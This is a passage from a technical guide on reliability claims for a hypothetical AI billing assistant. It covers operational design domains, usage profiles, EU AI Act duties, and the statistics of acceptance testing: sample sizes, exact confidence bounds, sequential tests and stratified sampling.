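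A billing assistant may have more difficulty than a car in recognising when it has left its ODD. A car can often measure its speed or detect rain, but the assistant mostly has to infer its conditions from what the customer types. A conversation that starts with a duplicate charge may turn into a report of fraud by the third message. The company should therefore test how often the assistant detects such a change, using conversations that start inside the ODD and then leave it.

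### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties many of its duties to a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider (usually the supplier) intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's sales materials and public statements help define this purpose, along with its instructions and technical documents. A supplier that excludes foreign-currency disputes in the manual but advertises help with "any billing problem" may therefore have given its product a wider purpose than the one it tested.

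Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". It covers only high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so it probably would not apply to the billing assistant.

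A declared accuracy figure is a measurement, so Hsu and colleagues are a little harsh in objecting that the Act leaves the reliability of a deployed agent unmeasured. But the provider may have measured accuracy on a different mix of cases from the buyer's, and the difference can be large, as in the example of the two hypothetical billing companies.

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, Article 15 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, so suppliers should check which date now applies to their product.

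### Where the number goes

The formats also differ in who is responsible for each part of the claim.

| Format | Who writes the context | Who checks | Is a number required? | What happens outside the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Reliability Profile | The institution using the agent | The institution, or an independent assessor at Level 3 | Some floors need a threshold, but there is no standard failure rate | The claim no longer holds, and the agent should stop, refuse or ask for help |
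| FDA context of use | The company submitting the evidence | The company and FDA | Performance estimates with confidence intervals, but no pass mark | The company has to establish credibility again for the new context |
| Driving standards | The manufacturer | Depends on the country; UL 4600 calls for independent assessment | No standard failure rate | The driver takes over, or the car reaches a safe state by itself |
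| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | The provider for most listed uses, an outside body for some | A declared level of accuracy, but no minimum | A buyer that changes the purpose may take on the provider's duties |

These formats reasonably leave the number open, because a failure rate that is tolerable for a billing assistant could be unacceptable for a car. A company that used the Profile for the billing assistant could add the billing claim's 2.5% test as its own minimum requirement. It should record the number of test conversations and the mix of disputes alongside that requirement, so that later readers can tell whether the result still applies if the mix changes.

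## Describing the environment and how often each demand occurs

The billing claim covers customers with consumer accounts who write in English about charges from the past year. A tester needs more detail to decide which conversations to test and how many of each kind. The company can provide it by listing the conditions that the claim covers and excludes (the ODD), then estimating how often each kind of demand occurs (the operational profile).

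### Listing the conditions

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending operational design domains (ODDs) from driving to AI in general. She argued that general-purpose models have too many applications to assess their risks without a defined operating envelope. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) includes non-physical conditions in the ODD, namely access restrictions, policy zones and privacy constraints. For example, hospital policy might forbid a robot from crossing a crowded corridor at certain hours, even if the robot is able to do so.

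Most of the billing assistant's conditions are of this non-physical sort. Here is a small ODD for it, with hypothetical details.

| Condition | Covered | Excluded | How software can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English, including imperfect English | Any other language, or a switch partway through | A language detector, which is weak on very short messages |
| Dispute type | Duplicate charge, missing refund, foreign-currency charge | Suspected fraud and everything else | Only by interpreting what the customer writes |
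| Account type | Consumer | Business | A field in the account record |
| Age of charge | Up to a year | Older | The date of the charge, once the assistant knows which charge it is |
| Documents | Up to three PDFs or photos | Video, locked files, illegible photos | File type is easy to check, legibility is harder |
| Tool states | Account summary loaded, policy search working and up to date | Either tool down, or old policies in the search | Error codes and timestamps |

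The last column matters because the assistant has to recognise these boundaries while a customer is waiting. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to check a boundary at run time. For a system that finds runways in images, software can check variables such as the aircraft's position, or features of the image such as its brightness. The two kinds of boundary do not always match. In the billing ODD, account type is a database field, so the assistant can check it with near certainty. Fraud is much harder to detect, because "I don't recognise this charge" could mean a stolen card or a forgotten subscription.

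The company can test each boundary before relying on it. It collects past conversations from just inside and just outside the boundary, asks two people to label them using only the customer's messages, and runs the software check on the same messages. If the two people often disagree, the boundary needs clearer wording. If they agree with each other but not with the software, the check needs to be improved.

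Suppose that 2% of 10,000 monthly conversations involve suspected fraud, and that the check catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of ordinary disputes. Each month, the assistant would handle 20 suspected fraud cases that it should have passed on, and it would hand over 294 customers unnecessarily. If software cannot detect a boundary at all, the assistant will still receive the excluded demands and answer them. The company should then either redraw the boundary around something software can detect or include those demands in the tests.

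*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) points out that clear boundaries also make it possible to measure how much of the ODD a test set covers. The first draft of a boundary may be wrong. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) gives each condition an explicit limit and then refines the limits using simulation results. The billing company could similarly lower its limit of three documents if failures rose sharply at the third. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the whole ODD from data, because experts struggle to write one for a complex system. An ODD derived this way may miss conditions that nobody recorded, so people should still review it.

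### One classifier, three accuracies

Two testers can cover the same conditions and get different results if they test them in different proportions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The seller guarantees 90% accuracy in Germany, and the customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 photos. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Wiesbrock puts Germany's ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%.

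So one tester would comfortably accept the classifier and the other would reject it, although each tested it on both animals and neither made a measurement error. Both could have arrived at 90.7% by weighting their results to match the real mix of animals.

Even the 90.7% assumes that people photograph their cats as often as their dogs, because 3 to 4 is a ratio of pets and the classifier receives photos. An operational profile has to describe demands, so the billing assistant's profile needs the share of disputes that are about foreign-currency charges, which may be very different from the share of customers who have such charges.

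### From separate frequencies to a full profile

Wiesbrock's method starts with an *ontology*, a structured description of the things in an environment, their properties and their relations. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, such as "black dog". Wiesbrock then adds a probability to every class and calls the result a *probabilistically extended ontology*. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, the class "black dog" has probability 1/7.

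Six conditions with four values each already make 4,096 combinations, and few companies have statistics on all of them. Wiesbrock therefore asks instead for the *marginal frequency* of each property, meaning how often it occurs regardless of the others, and for statements about how the properties depend on each other, such as "it never snows when the temperature is warm or hot". An algorithm then computes a full probability distribution from these inputs.

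Here is a hypothetical billing version. Duplicate charges make up 70% of disputes, missing refunds 25% and foreign-currency charges 5%. Customers attach nothing in 66% of conversations, a screenshot in 30% and a receipt in another currency in 4%. The company adds one rule, that a receipt in another currency comes only with a foreign-currency dispute. If everything else is independent, the full profile is:

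| | No attachment | Screenshot | Receipt in another currency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 48.1% | 21.9% | 0% | 70% |
| Missing refund | 17.2% | 7.8% | 0% | 25% |
| Foreign-currency charge | 0.7% | 0.3% | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 66% | 30% | 4% | 100% |

Without the rule, only 0.2% of test conversations would combine a foreign-currency dispute with such a receipt, though that combination may be the hardest for the assistant to handle. Another 3.8% would contain combinations that never occur.

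Many dependencies are looser than this. Afternoons are usually warmer than nights, but not always. Wiesbrock describes such a tendency with a curve $F$, where $F(t)$ is the typical temperature at time $t$. Among all the joint distributions $P$ with the right marginal frequencies for time and temperature, the algorithm picks the one that minimises

$$\sum_{t,T} P(t,T)\,\bigl|T-F(t)\bigr|,$$

which is the average distance between the temperature $T$ and the curve. This is an optimal transport problem, and standard software can solve it. The solution usually follows the curve too closely, so a noise setting spreads the probability out again while keeping the marginal frequencies fixed.

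To create a test, the tester draws a class according to its probability and then chooses specific details. In Wiesbrock's railway example, a "fast" vehicle (50 to 150 km/h) might become one travelling at 87 km/h. Wiesbrock recommends subdividing the classes until every case within a class probably has the same failure rate, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. The billing company could instead split a class whenever it finds that the assistant does much worse on part of it than on the rest.

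A profile also lets a tester check groups separately. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on a railway track. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million, so it roughly meets the limit on average if there are equal numbers of each. Wiesbrock would require the detector to meet the limit for each group, and would test this with cases drawn from the part of the profile that describes that group. The billing company could likewise test separately for customers who write English as a second language.

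There is still little evidence for the method. A research project built a rudimentary railway version and used it to generate test cases for an object detector, but Wiesbrock lists an in-depth trial and a comparison with conventional methods as next steps. Many other tables would also fit the same inputs as the completed one. Where a combination matters and logs exist, the company should count how often it occurs in the logs.

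### When the mix is uncertain

Each share so far has been a single number, but HIP-LLM, the framework behind the earlier GPT-4o example, can also treat the shares as uncertain. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divide each domain into subdomains. They estimate the success rate in each subdomain from test results, then weight these rates by how often each subdomain comes up in use.

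HIP-LLM is "hierarchical" because subdomains in the same domain share information, so a failure estimate for a subdomain with few tests can also draw on results from related subdomains. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals. GPT-5-mini and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B both made no mistakes in 20 runs on pages with a single hazard statement, but the upper end of the estimated failure rate on those pages was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini and 13.7% for Qwen. The estimates differ because the method also took into account pages with several statements, where Qwen had failed 30 of 70 runs and GPT-5-mini none.

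"Imprecise" refers to the starting beliefs. A Bayesian calculation begins with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. HIP-LLM uses a set of starting beliefs and reports the range of answers. In a simplified, hypothetical example, the billing assistant fails 3 of 30 foreign-currency tests. One expert's starting belief is equivalent to having seen one failure in 20 earlier conversations, and another's to having seen five in 20. Their updated estimates are 4/50 and 8/50, or 8% and 16%. With 30 failures in 300 tests, the estimates would be 9.7% and 10.9%, so the choice of expert would matter much less.

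Vague beliefs can be hard to translate accurately. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider an expert who thinks a model is 80–90% reliable, and convert that belief into separate ranges for two settings of the starting belief. But combining the low end of one range with the high end of the other implies 67% reliability, which the expert never suggested. Assessors should check what such combinations imply before using them.

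The effect of an uncertain mix depends on how uneven a model is. The two reading sets on which the older GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% were BoolQ (yes/no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (high-school reading questions). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a more even 90.0% and 84.0%. If a company knows only that the harder questions make up between 10% and 30% of use, a weighted average gives:

| Share of harder questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
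|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 30% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

A cautious claim for GPT-4o would use the lower figure, about 80%. Better usage data could therefore raise the claim by up to seven percentage points for GPT-4o, but by only about one for Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-4o's 55.2% may be a mistake. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the same questions, and the paper describes its plots as showing GPT-4o ahead on them. The arithmetic is the same for any model with uneven performance.

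Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran a simulation with a known true reliability of 58.6%. With the smaller amount of test data, using the true profile instead of one based on dataset sizes cut a simple method's error from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points. But with ten times the data, it raised the error slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Two of HIP-LLM's median estimates also lie outside their reported 90% intervals, which should be impossible. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that HIP-LLM beats simpler methods, although the case for weighting by use doesn't depend on it.

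With more than two kinds of demand, the company can still find the worst mix by hand. It gives every kind its lowest plausible share, then assigns the remainder in order of failure rate, highest first, raising each kind to its highest plausible share until nothing remains. Suppose that duplicate charges make up 60–75% of disputes, missing refunds 20–30% and foreign-currency charges 3–10%, and that the hypothetical assistant A fails on 0.5%, 2% and 20% of them, respectively. The worst mix is 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives a failure rate of 2.9%. The best is 75%, 22% and 3%, which gives 1.4%. If all these failures were serious, the assistant might not meet the 2.5% limit, so a cautious company would reject it for now.

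The company then has to decide whether to collect more usage data or run more tests. In the chemicals study, Tunctürk and colleagues combined three models by majority vote. When they assumed that 20% of demands were pages with a single hazard statement, the range for the estimated failure rate was 2.6 percentage points wide. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range to only 3.8 points, so most of the uncertainty came from the limited testing. This is unsurprising in a study of nine substances, and usage data could easily matter more for a company with thousands of test results and no logs.

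### Variation within one demand

A profile might treat "duplicate charge" as one entry, but customers present it in many ways. Zhao adds a second distribution for this, written here as $K(v \mid x)$, which is the share of customers with demand $x$ who present it as version $v$. If $p(x,v)$ is the chance of failure on that version, the failure probability for the whole demand is

$$p(x) = \sum_v K(v \mid x)\,p(x,v).$$

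Suppose that 80% of customers with a duplicate charge type a short message, 15% paste part of a statement and 5% upload a photo. Suppose also that assistant A fails on 0.3%, 1% and 2.2% of these, respectively. Weighted by how often each version occurs, the average failure rate is 0.5%, as in the earlier example. A robustness test with equal numbers of each version would give about 1.2%, more than twice the rate customers would see.

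A tester samples correctly by first drawing a dispute from the profile and then drawing one version of it from $K$. A random sample of real conversations already covers both steps, because the wording and format vary as they do in use. Zhao warns against counting this variation again. A tester who measured a 0.5% failure rate on real conversations and then added a margin for awkward formats would count the same failures twice.

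A company with only one tidy version of each dispute needs to add variation. An LLM can easily write paraphrases, but some will change the problem. For example, if "I was charged twice" becomes "I was charged again", it could describe a subscription renewal. Zhao suggests using customers' own edits and alternative phrasings, or asking people to express the same request in their own words. Someone should check that each version still has the same acceptable answers.

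If the document search returns policy passages in a varying order, the test should run the real search, because shuffling the passages at random might test orders that customers never trigger. When the company does not know how common each version is, it can use the least favourable plausible mix, as it did for kinds of dispute. For example, photos might make up 15% of duplicate-charge disputes instead of 5%, replacing typed messages, which would make the failure rate on those disputes about 0.7%.

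### Logs, pilots and experts

Logs of past conversations are usually the best source of frequencies, but the channel affects which customers appear in them. A telephone log omits customers who gave up in the queue and includes people who would never use a chat assistant. Zhao also notes that some important groups have few records, that privacy rules limit what a company can use, and that feedback comes from a selective group of customers. The company can collect extra examples of rare disputes, as long as it excludes them when estimating how often those disputes occur.

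The categories must also be identifiable from the inputs in the log. Tunctürk and colleagues divided chemicals by their number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. They point out that sorting a usage log this way would require a proxy visible in the input, such as molecule size. The category "disputes that the customer should win" has the same problem, but "disputes that mention two charges" can be identified from the input.

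A pilot shows how customers write to the assistant itself, but volunteers may be more patient than other customers, and a pilot in March will miss the holiday season. It may also be small. For small logs, Tunctürk and colleagues give a simple range for the expected share of each kind of demand. If $m$ of $M$ logged demands are of one kind, the range runs from

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s},$$

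where $s$ is the weight given to prior beliefs. With $s=2$ and 3 foreign-currency disputes in a hypothetical pilot of 50 conversations, the range is 5.8% to 9.6%. A kind of dispute that never appeared would still get an upper value of 3.8%, which is useful because its absence from 50 conversations does not show that it never occurs.

But this range covers only uncertainty about prior beliefs. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 50 is much wider, about 1% to 17%, because a different 50 customers could easily have produced a different count. A cautious company should use the wider range, and it should date the profile because the mix will change.

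Experts can fill gaps in the records, but they may remember unusual disputes better than routine ones. Asking support staff for ranges is safer than asking for single numbers, and asking each person separately keeps them from copying the most senior person's answer. Public statistics, which Wiesbrock uses for weather, can help describe background conditions but are less likely to show what customers will ask.

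### Before any usage data exist

A company launching its first assistant may have no logs. It can still declare a profile, as Tunctürk and colleagues did, but it should state in the claim that the profile's shares are assumptions. Dataset sizes are a poor substitute for logs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used them as weights in their experiments, but warn that this does not make them suitable for real deployments.

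A better option is to calculate how wrong the assumption can be before the claim fails. With company 1's mix of disputes, assistant A fails in 1.85% of conversations. If the other two kinds of dispute keep their relative proportions, the failure rate reaches 2.5% when foreign-currency disputes make up 8.4% of the total. Staff may be able to judge whether the share will stay below 8.4% even if they cannot estimate it precisely.

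The company can also make a claim that doesn't depend on how often each kind of dispute occurs. If the failure rate is below 2.5% for every kind of dispute in the ODD, it is below 2.5% for any mix of them. Assistant A would meet this condition for duplicate charges and missing refunds, where it fails on at most 2%, but not for foreign-currency charges. The company could therefore launch with the first two and send foreign-currency disputes to staff. This approach takes more testing because each kind of dispute needs its own evidence. The condition also has to hold for the versions of each dispute that customers send.

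A small pilot in which staff approve every answer can then provide the first real data on how often each demand occurs. The company can then replay the logged conversations through a new release and reweight its earlier test results to match the pilot's mix of demands.

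## Choosing the number of tests and deciding whether to accept

To accept the billing claim, the company needs a 95% upper confidence bound on the assistant's failure rate that is below the hypothetical 2.5% limit. The number of test conversations required depends on the assistant's true failure rate and how many failures the company will tolerate in the test. The calculations are simplest if the tester draws each conversation independently from the operational profile and the oracle never makes a mistake. They need correcting if conversations are related or the oracle is fallible.

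### Tests without a single failure

The cheapest plan accepts the assistant only if it gets through $n$ conversations without a serious failure. If the true rate of serious failures is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The company wants an assistant that fails at exactly the 2.5% limit to pass no more than 5% of the time, so it solves

$$(1-0.025)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.975} \approx 118.3,$$

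and rounds up to 119 conversations. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 clean conversations and a limit of 0.01% about 30,000, so testing alone soon becomes impractical for very low rates.

A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives nearly the same answers. Because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the plan needs about $3/p$ clean tests. Similarly, $n$ clean tests give an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. A supplier with 40 clean conversations has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 7% or 8%.

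The 119-test plan protects the buyer, but the supplier can run a high risk of having an acceptable assistant rejected. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1.8% meets the claim, but has only a $0.982^{119}$, or about 12%, chance of completing 119 conversations without a failure. To pass four times out of five, it would need a true failure rate of about 0.19%, one-thirteenth of what the claim allows.

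### Allowing some failures

A test plan must control two risks. The *buyer's risk* is the chance of accepting an assistant whose true failure rate is at or above the limit. The *supplier's risk* is the chance of rejecting an assistant whose true failure rate is a stated lower value, such as 1.8%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows for a similar test that the buyer's risk is highest when the true rate is exactly at the limit, so a plan that keeps the risk to 5% there also keeps it to 5% or less for every worse assistant. *Power* is the chance of accepting the better assistant, or one minus the supplier's risk.

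Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of tests. Write $p_0$ for the limit and $p_1$ for the better rate. For a buyer's risk of 5% and a supplier's risk of 20%, it becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\left(0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + 1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

With $p_0$ = 2.5% and $p_1$ = 1.8%, this approximate formula gives about 2,800 conversations. Exact binomial probabilities give a slightly smaller plan of 2,703 conversations, with up to 54 serious failures allowed. Wiesbrock uses α for the supplier's risk, while many other authors use it for the buyer's, so a contract should name the risks in words.

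Each plan below keeps the buyer's risk at or just under 5%. The last three columns give the chance that an assistant passes if its true rate is 1.8%, 1% or 0.5%.

| Conversations | Serious failures allowed | Passes at 1.8% | Passes at 1% | Passes at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 0 | 12% | 30% | 55% |
| 250 | 2 | 17% | 54% | 87% |
| 471 | 6 | 26% | 80% | 99% |
| 1,158 | 20 | 48% | 99% | over 99% |
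| 2,703 | 54 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

Halving the gap between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. A supplier who improved the assistant from 1.8% to 1% could use the 471-test plan instead of the 2,703-test one and have the same chance of passing. This can save a lot of money. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing AI agents, puts the cost of a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15. At those prices, 2,703 runs would cost about $13,500 to $40,500, excluding the cost of reviewing the results. A billing conversation should be much cheaper to run, but a person may still have to read it.

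The company has to choose its row before it sees any results. If it could pick whichever row the assistant happened to satisfy, the buyer's risk would be higher than 5%.

### Calculating the upper bound

The standard exact bound is named after Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. If the tester sees $x$ failures in $n$ conversations, the 95% upper bound $U$ is the failure rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

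$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

In a spreadsheet, the formula BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n−x) gives the upper bound. All the plans in the table come from this equation, so an assistant passes exactly when its upper bound is below 2.5%.

Many evaluation reports use a normal approximation instead, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed failure rate. The resulting bound can be far too low when failures are few. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the approximate bound is 0% even after a single test. With one failure in 110 conversations, the approximate bound is 2.4%, while the exact bound is 4.2%. A company that tested 110 conversations and relied on the approximation would accept an assistant that failed at most once. An assistant whose true failure rate is at the 2.5% limit would be accepted about 24% of the time.

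Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test sets from models with known accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The simulated models' accuracy was spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the problem is probably worse for systems that rarely fail. The quality of the approximation depends mostly on the number of failures. With 54 failures in 2,703 conversations, the approximate upper bound on the failure rate is 2.44% and the exact bound is 2.50%.

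Bowyer and colleagues prefer another approximation, the Wilson interval, because the Clopper-Pearson interval is often wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that Wilson coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%. That is accurate enough to describe a model's performance, but an acceptance test has to hold the buyer's risk to a specific limit. A one-sided Wilson bound falls below 2.5% after 106 clean conversations, yet an assistant that fails at exactly that rate has a 6.8% chance of producing 106 clean conversations. The exact bound is therefore the better choice for the billing claim.

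### Accept, reject or neither

Zhao illustrates the decision with an estimated serious-failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, which 12 serious failures in 670 conversations would give. The company should not accept the claim, because a true rate of 2.6% or 2.8% is still plausible. But the results don't refute the claim either. Their 95% lower bound is about 1.0%, so the assistant may be well within the limit.

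With 670 conversations, the company could accept the claim after 9 or fewer serious failures, because the upper bound would then be below 2.5%. It could reject the claim as false after 25 or more, because the lower bound would then be above 2.5%. A result of 10 to 24 failures would be inconclusive.

AgentAssay builds this third verdict into its tests. It computes a 95% Wilson interval for the success rate and returns "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its tests. After 50 tests, the lower end of the interval is about 79%, and after 100 it is about 83%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 it is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

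An inconclusive result should normally stop a release, because the claim requires positive evidence. More testing might help in that case, whereas after a clear failure the supplier needs to improve the assistant or narrow the claim.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from car safety of what a large test can show. The goal is to show with 99.99% confidence that a hypothetical component for recognising stop signs misses no more than 0.2% of them. The plan uses 100,000 images of stop signs from German public streets and requires fewer than 149 misses.

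A zero-failure plan could support the same claim with only 4,601 images, but a component that missed 0.1% of signs, half the permitted rate, would have just a 1% chance of passing. The 100,000-image plan would almost certainly accept that component. The larger test also leaves room to account for other sources of failure. Kläs and colleagues suppose that 0.05% of real uses fall outside the intended conditions, for instance because the car has crossed into France, and make the worst-case assumption that the component fails in all of them. The test then has to show a miss rate of about 0.15% instead of 0.2%.

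### Stopping early

A tester who monitors the results will be tempted to stop as soon as they look good. Suppose the company checks after 119, 188, 250 and 308 conversations, and accepts if it has seen at most zero, one, two or three serious failures, respectively. Each check would be a valid plan on its own, with a buyer's risk of just under 5%, but using all four gives an assistant at the 2.5% limit four chances to pass and raises that risk to about 11%.

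A simple remedy is to plan the looks and divide the 5% among them. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026), a language for specifying and checking study designs, uses this rule for planned interim analyses. With four looks at 1.25% each, the billing company would need 174 clean conversations to accept at the first look, instead of 119. The rule requires somewhat more data than necessary because it ignores the fact that the looks share most of their data.

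Group sequential methods, common in clinical trials, account for that overlap. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies one to 206 models that process images and text. The evaluation cost fell by 80% when testing stopped once the score was known to within 2.5 percentage points. The billing company cannot expect to save as much, because it has to distinguish 1.8% from 2.5%. But it could use another of the paper's stopping rules, which ends the test once the result is confidently above or below a threshold.

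Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* allows a decision after every conversation. It compares two failure rates chosen in advance, here 1.8% and 2.5%. A clean conversation is slightly more likely at 1.8%, while a failure is much more likely at 2.5%, so one failure offsets about 46 clean conversations. The tester keeps a running score, adding 1 for each clean conversation and subtracting 46 for each serious failure. With a buyer's risk of 5% and a supplier's risk of 20%, the company accepts when the score reaches 388 and rejects when it falls to −218.

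This takes about 1,700 conversations on average if the true rate is 1.8%, and about 1,100 if it is 2.5%. The fixed plan with the same risks takes 2,703. An unlucky run can take more than that, so the company should set a maximum in advance and treat the result as inconclusive if the run reaches it.

Bhardwaj reports that Wald's test cut the number of trials by 78% in experiments with five models and three kinds of task. A worked example in the same paper gives averages of 52 trials for a healthy agent and 34 for one that has got worse, compared with 109 for a fixed test. According to the paper's formulas, these figures should be about 54 for both agents and 190 for the fixed test.

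If the company cannot say in advance when it will stop testing, perhaps because its reviewers may be needed elsewhere, it can use a *confidence sequence*. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as a series of confidence sets whose coverage holds at all times simultaneously. With a 95% sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that the sets computed after each conversation all contain the true rate, so the company can stop at any point for any reason.

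Many of these methods work like a bet. The company starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the assistant's failure rate is below 2.5%. Each conversation without a serious failure multiplies the money by 0.982/0.975, or about 1.007, and each serious failure multiplies it by 0.018/0.025, or 0.72. If the true rate is exactly 2.5%, the bet is fair, and if it is higher, the bet loses money on average. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 5%. The company can therefore accept the claim as soon as the money reaches $20, which takes 419 conversations if there are no failures. On average, it takes about 790 if the true rate is 1% and about 2,700 if it is 1.8%.

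The choice of method makes a big difference. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the observed rate, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. This margin takes no account of how rare failures are. With $\delta$ = 5%, it would take about 67,000 conversations to get from an observed rate of 1.8% to an upper bound of 2.5%.

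A guarantee that holds at any stopping time may still cover only the tasks in the test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, use bets to decide whether any proposed change to a program improves its score on a fixed set of tasks. Their method can also return "none better" or "undecided". In six recorded runs, one version settled every decision correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. But the guarantee covers only those scores, so it would not extend to future customers unless the tasks were representative.

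### Testing some disputes more than others

A random sample of 2,000 conversations at company 1 would include only about 100 foreign-currency disputes, although assistant A fails on 20% of them. In *stratified sampling*, the tester decides how many disputes of each kind to test and then weights the results by their shares in actual use. If $W_k$ is the share of kind $k$, and $x_k$ of its $n_k$ tests fail, the estimated failure rate is

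$$\hat r = \sum_k W_k \frac{x_k}{n_k}, \qquad \text{with variance} \quad \sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}.$$

*Proportional allocation* gives each kind its natural share of the tests. *Neyman allocation*, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes for evaluations with a limited labelling budget, also gives more tests to the kinds with more variable results, in proportion to $W_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. For assistant A at company 1, treating all its failures as serious, the two allocations are:

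| Kind of dispute | Share | Failure rate | Proportional tests | Neyman tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 70% | 0.5% | 1,400 | 946 |
| Missing refund | 25% | 2% | 500 | 671 |
| Foreign-currency charge | 5% | 20% | 100 | 383 |

The Neyman sample would contain about 95 failures, a raw rate of 4.7%, but weighting corrects the estimate to about 1.85%. In this example, 1,200 conversations chosen by Neyman allocation would estimate the overall rate as precisely as 2,000 drawn at random. Proportional allocation would reduce the number needed by only about 10%.

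Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates that the company is still trying to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates them with a pilot of 10 cases of each kind, adding half a success and half a failure to the counts for each kind so that none appears perfectly predictable. That pilot would be too small for the billing assistant. If it produced two foreign-currency failures and no others, Neyman allocation would assign 67% of the remaining tests to duplicate charges, 24% to refunds and 10% to foreign-currency charges, which is close to proportional allocation. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends proportional allocation as the default, because Neyman allocation based on poor predictions can make the estimate much less precise.

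The Clopper-Pearson formula does not apply to a weighted sum, so the upper bound must be calculated differently. One safe method is to divide the 5% risk among the kinds of dispute, calculate a bound for each, and weight the bounds. Suppose the Neyman sample produces 5, 13 and 77 failures. The weighted estimate is 1.9%, but the safe bound is 3.0%, which is above the 2.5% limit, so the company could not accept. A simple random sample of 2,000 with 37 failures would have a bound of 2.4%, and the company could accept. A normal approximation for the stratified sample gives about 2.2%, but it relies on only five failures for the kind of dispute that makes up 70% of use. Before using it, the company should simulate many tests of assistants whose overall failure rate is 2.5%, with different combinations of rates for the kinds of dispute, and check that no more than 5% pass.

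A random sample is therefore often the simplest choice for a single acceptance decision. Stratified sampling is more useful when the company also needs a result for each kind of dispute or expects the mix of disputes to change.

### Fixing the system and testing it again

Suppose the assistant fails on three of 119 test conversations. The supplier reads the transcripts, adds an instruction for each problem and runs the same 119 conversations again without a failure. This result is not evidence for the 2.5% claim, because the supplier changed the assistant to pass those same conversations. The new instructions could have fixed those three failures and left the failure rate on all other conversations unchanged.

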